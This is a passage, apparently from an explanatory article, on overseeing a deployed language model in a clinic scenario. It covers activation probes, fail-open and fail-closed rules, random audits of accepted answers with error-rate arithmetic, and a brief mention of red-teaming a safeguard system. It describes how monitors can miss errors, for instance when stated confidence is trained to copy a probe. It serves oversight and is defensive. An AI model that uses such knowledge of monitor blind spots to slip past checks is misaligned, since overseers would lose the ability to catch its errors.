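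Probes can also save money on simpler tasks. Goodfire reports that Rakuten deployed them to find personal data in text, at a cost 10 to 500 times lower than common setups that use a language model as a judge. Probes on one model's activations scored 96%, while the same model scored 51% when asked directly.

A deployed monitor also needs a rule for missing scores. *Undercurrent* (2026), software for running probes while a model generates text, lets operators set a time limit and choose whether to let the response through ("fail open") or stop it ("fail closed") when a probe exceeds the limit. For drug questions, the clinic should fail closed and send the answer to a person.

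### Random audits of accepted answers

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. The company looked for missed attacks by having people try to break the system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Someone overseeing ordinary answers can look for missed errors more simply, by grading some of the answers the system accepted.

In the clinic's example, 35 of the 165 errors have high scores on both signals, so reviewing disagreements will never find them. The model may have learned a false fact, or a misleading document may have raised both scores. Developers may also have trained stated confidence to copy a probe, in which case agreement between the two is little evidence that the answer is right. The clinic won't notice if these errors become more common as long as it grades only low-scored answers.

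Suppose the clinic accepts answers only when both scores are high and grades 50 of them each month, chosen at random. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding at least six errors is

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{50}{k} e^k (1-e)^{50-k}.$$

At the expected error rate of 5%, the clinic should find two or three errors, and six or more would be unlikely. The last column shows a larger audit with a similar risk of a false alarm.

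| True error rate | Six or more errors in 50 answers | Sixteen or more errors in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% | 86% |
| 15% | 78% | over 99% |

Six errors are a good reason to suspend automatic acceptance and test the signals again. They don't prove that anything has changed, since a year of monthly audits has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm even if the error rate stays at 5%. The small audit also usually misses a doubling of the error rate to 10%, so the clinic needs the larger audit if a doubling would be serious.

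The graders shouldn't see the confidence scores, because a high score could make them less careful. They also have to check the answers against a source outside the model, since a second model that has learned the same false fact would approve the same errors.

The audit also lets the clinic estimate the error rate for all its answers. Suppose the staff review all 300 low-scoring answers and find 130 errors, then audit 50 of the 700 accepted answers and find 3. Each audited answer represents 14 accepted ones, so the 3 errors represent about 42, for an estimated total of 172 errors in 1,000 answers. The true number in the example is 165. If the clinic counted only the errors it found, it would get 133 and overestimate the model's accuracy.
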